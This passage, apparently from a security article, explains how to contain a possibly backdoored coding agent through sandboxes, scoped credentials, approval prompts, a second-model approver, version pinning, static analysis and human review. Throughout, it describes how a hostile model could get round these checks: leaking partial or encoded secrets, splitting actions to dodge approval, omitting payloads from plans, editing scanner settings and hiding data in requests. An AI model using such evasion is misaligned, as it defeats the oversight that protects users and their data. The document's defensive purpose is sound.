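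Singh and Srinivasa next blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a secret file. This stopped most of the leaks without disrupting ordinary work, but two attacks got through by sending only part of a line. If the file contained `PASSWORD=tulip7`, for example, the agent could send `tulip7`. A hostile model could also encode the secret, and no filter can check for every encoding. These were small studies of a single model, but the filter would have the same weakness with any model.

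Sandboxing can also save users work. Claude Code runs more commands without asking when a sandbox limits the harm they can do, and Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts as a result, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Credentials

A sandbox can't leak a credential that never enters it, as Anthropic says in an account of its own products quoted by Willison (2026). But the agent often still needs the access the credential provides, for instance to upload its changes. A program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and upload the changes for the agent, after checking that they are going to the right branch of the right repository.

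If a credential has to be inside the sandbox, it should give access to as little as possible for as short a time as possible. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends narrow, short-lived credentials in place of permanent keys. It cites the security company Wiz, whose research on the group that attacked Trivy and LiteLLM found that stolen credentials were used within hours. A token that expires after 30 minutes would probably be useless by then.

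A short token lifetime is less useful against a hostile agent, because the agent can use the token while it is still valid. The token's permissions then matter more than its lifetime. If the token can only create a branch in one repository, the agent can't use it to delete another repository or publish a release.

Limiting an agent's permissions takes work, mostly in setup and maintenance. Someone has to work out which permissions each job needs, and the job fails if they leave one out. Many teams avoid that trouble by giving the agent a developer's own account, which lets a hostile model reach everything the developer can.

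### Approval prompts

When a harness requires approval for each command, a user can in principle stop any harmful one. But users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested what happens when a command is harmful.

In one coding study, 1,053 professional testers worked in a special test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

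Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer with a live database on the same machine might read more carefully. But even developers three times as careful as the testers would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns tool makers not to interpret repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline.

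Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide sensibly. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A hostile model could write the script first and then ask to run it.

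Asking users fewer and better questions might help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a hostile model can leave the payload out of its plan, as the backdoored models in *SilentCall* left it out of their replies.

Approval also protects only against actions that the policy requires the user to approve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with payments and found that an agent could always avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small enough pieces, unless the policy also limited the total. A coding agent could likewise spread an attack over several commands, each allowed by a rule the user has already accepted.

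An attacker may also be able to change or bypass the settings that restrict an agent. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let attackers use text in a project's source files to make the agent change the editor's settings, so that later commands needed no approval. In versions of Cursor before 2.3, some commands built into the shell ran even when the list of permitted commands was empty. Vendors can fix such flaws, but a team that distrusts its model should still keep the agent's settings where the agent can't write to them.

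### A second model as approver

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for manual approval, and it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of the company's plans on 14 August 2026. A second model checks actions that could do serious harm. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a hostile agent can't use them to get a command approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that blocks anything doubtful, followed by a slower one that reconsiders what the first blocked.

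Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study (89%). In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, so the check takes up little of users' time.

None of these cases came from a backdoored model. In the nearest test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to guide the improvements, so auto mode would probably miss more than 7% of new ones.

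Auto mode has no effect on the third payload. Edits inside the project don't go to the second model, because developers can review them later in the version history. Anthropic also says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review for changes to important infrastructure.

### Pinned versions and delayed updates

Pinning a dependency to an exact version keeps a new malicious release from being installed automatically. Coding agents have dependencies of their own, including the tool servers they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

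Many projects don't pin them. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, analysed a September 2026 scan of 3,171 public GitHub repositories with configuration files for coding agents. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and tool servers. The table shows how many of these setups had each of three security exposures.

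| Exposure | Setups | Share of all setups |
|---|---|---|
| A tool server with no fixed package version | 260 | 9.8% |
| Permission in the settings to run almost any command | 67 | 2.5% |
| A skill that approves a broad range of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% |

Among the 1,063 setups that used MCP, 24.5% had an unpinned server. The broad permissions often look narrower than they are. For instance, a rule that allows all Python commands lets the agent run any program it can write in Python.

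Kapner and colleagues read the configuration files but didn't test whether anyone could exploit these exposures, and a sandbox might make some of them harmless. They found the repositories mainly through public lists, marketplaces and GitHub topics, so private company projects may be more or less exposed.

Pinning requires some maintenance, because someone has to approve each new version. A pinned package may still fetch unpinned dependencies, unless the team records those too. The installer must also check what it has received, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell failed to do. If the recorded version is already malicious, pinning keeps it in place.

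Waiting to install new versions gives other people time to discover an attack. On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to Thoughtworks, and may have affected up to 5,000 users. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages after about two and a half hours. A team that waited 24 hours before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks.

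Waiting works only if someone notices the attack in the meantime. Malware that stays inactive for a week would outlast a one-day delay. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for patches that the team has verified.

A hostile agent can undermine both measures by changing the recorded version or adding a package of its own. The team can prevent this by making the agent install packages from an internal server that offers only approved versions. Neither measure affects a payload in the model's weights, and such a payload may have been there for months before the trigger appears.

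### Static analysis

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A typical analyser follows data through the program and reports any place where the data could do harm. In the shop's search page, it would report that text from the search box becomes part of a database command without a safe method such as a parameterised query.

Analysers can check every change within minutes and with the same thoroughness each time. The main drawback is that someone has to sort out the false alarms. In Andročec's experiment, about 11% of the raw findings were probably false, and that figure excludes findings that were correct but unimportant.

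How much an analyser catches depends on its rules. In *Poison with Style*, CodeShield missed whole types of flaw that CodeQL flagged. Both tools would have trouble with broken access control, such as an order page that shows customers each other's orders.

A hostile model can also work around the scanner. Yan and colleagues trained a model on flaws that scanners had failed to recognise. An agent could also add a comment that makes the scanner skip a line, or change the scanner's settings. A team can prevent changes to the settings by keeping them out of the agent's reach, and can have the scanner report every line skipped because of a comment.

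### Human review when agents write most of the code

A human reviewer can catch flaws that no rule describes, but only by reading the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a company whose developers adopted AI tools on a large scale. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

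The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, according to its own labels, about 90% of pull requests came from AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table shows the effect more clearly by converting these shares into counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

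| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than ever, but the number of pull requests that nobody had reviewed grew about ninefold.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but they are almost no help in detecting planted flaws. Teams undo a change when they notice a problem, and a good backdoor causes no noticeable problem, so the shop's injectable query could stay in the product for years.

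He and colleagues studied only one company, which encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller changes. Human review also fell partly because the company started approving some pull requests automatically late in the study.

Other research also suggests, though less consistently, that code review is weakening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review.

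AI reviewers help with the volume of pull requests, but developers who used AI for review in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) still had difficulty with it. A team that suspects the agent's model is compromised should also use an unrelated model for review.

### When two checks miss the same flaws

Teams often combine an analyser with human review in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Suppose a hostile model plants 100 flaws. The analyser catches 70, and reviewers catch half of the remaining 30. The number that reach the product is

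100 × (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.50) = 15.

The 50% in this calculation has to be the reviewers' success rate on flaws the analyser missed. Their success rate on flaws in general may be much higher, because those include the obvious ones. If the reviewers miss the same kind of flaw as the analyser, all 30 might reach the product.

Anthropic's tester study gives a real example of such an overlap. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 17 (14.6%) if they had done as well on them as on the rest. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

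Two automatic checks can also share a mistake. Kapner and colleagues wrote a second program to verify their scanner's results, and both programs wrongly treated a permission for the `find` command as dangerous. The researchers removed 62 false findings after reading Claude Code's documentation more closely. This shared error caused false alarms, but a similar one could make two scanners miss a real flaw.

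An attacker makes the overlap worse by choosing which flaws to plant. The analyser's 70% might come from tests on ordinary mistakes. If the attacker tests flaws against the analyser first and plants only those it misses, the analyser catches none of the 100. Reviewers who still catch half would let 50 through.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. For the order page, a person could write a test that logs in as one customer and tries to open another customer's order. The test would catch the flaw however the code looks, as long as the agent can't edit the test.

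### An agent that resolves issues in a private repository

Suppose the online shop keeps its code in a private repository and wants an agent to resolve issues that its staff report. The team doesn't fully trust the model and sets the agent up as follows:

1. Each issue gets a new virtual machine with a copy of the code and a test database of invented customers. The team deletes the machine when the job is done.
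2. The machine can connect only to the model and to an internal package server, which offers approved versions that are at least a few days old.
3. The machine holds no credentials. A program outside it uploads the agent's work to a new branch and can't merge anything. It rejects changes to the build pipeline, the scanner's settings and the agent's instruction files.
4. The pipeline tests the branch on another isolated machine, with no passwords and no internet access, because the branch may contain a script that the agent has planted.
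5. An analyser checks the change, a developer reviews it, and a person decides when to release it.

This setup needs few approval prompts. The team could limit them to new packages and new network addresses, which are rare enough for someone to review properly.

Suppose the model encounters its trigger and runs a command that deletes every file it can reach. The shop loses one copy of the code and perhaps an hour of the agent's work. On a developer's laptop, the same command could have destroyed unsaved work, and the live database too if the laptop held credentials for it.

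If an attacker tries to steal data through the agent, the agent finds no customer records or passwords. It can still read the source code, which it needs for its job. The network limit blocks a direct upload to the attacker's server, but the agent could hide information in its requests to the package server or in the text of its pull request. These routes are less useful to an outsider, who would also need access to the package server's logs or to the private repository.

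The connection to the model is a bigger gap, because the context the agent sends over it includes any source code the agent has read. An attacker who runs the model service, or a gateway in front of it, receives that code without needing a payload. The shop can close this route by running the model on its own hardware, but it then has to buy and maintain that hardware and may have to use a weaker model.

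The flaw gets much further than the other two payloads. The agent repairs the O'Brien crash with an injectable query, the tests pass, and the program outside the machine uploads an ordinary-looking change. A good analyser would probably catch this query. If the agent instead removes the check on who may open an order, the shop depends on its reviewer, or on a test written for that rule, to catch the change.

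After the release, limits on the agent's machine no longer help, because the flawed code runs on the live server. The shop can still reduce the damage by restricting the product's own permissions. If the search page uses a database account that can read only names and customer numbers, an attacker who exploits the query can't get addresses or delete orders.

The reviewer's time is the hardest part of this setup to expand. If the agent opens 30 pull requests a week and the developers can read only 15 properly, the shop could have them read every change to logins, payments, database queries and dependencies, and only a sample of the rest. A hostile model might then put a flaw in a file that looks unimportant. Limiting the agent to 15 pull requests a week is safer, but it gives up half of the agent's output.
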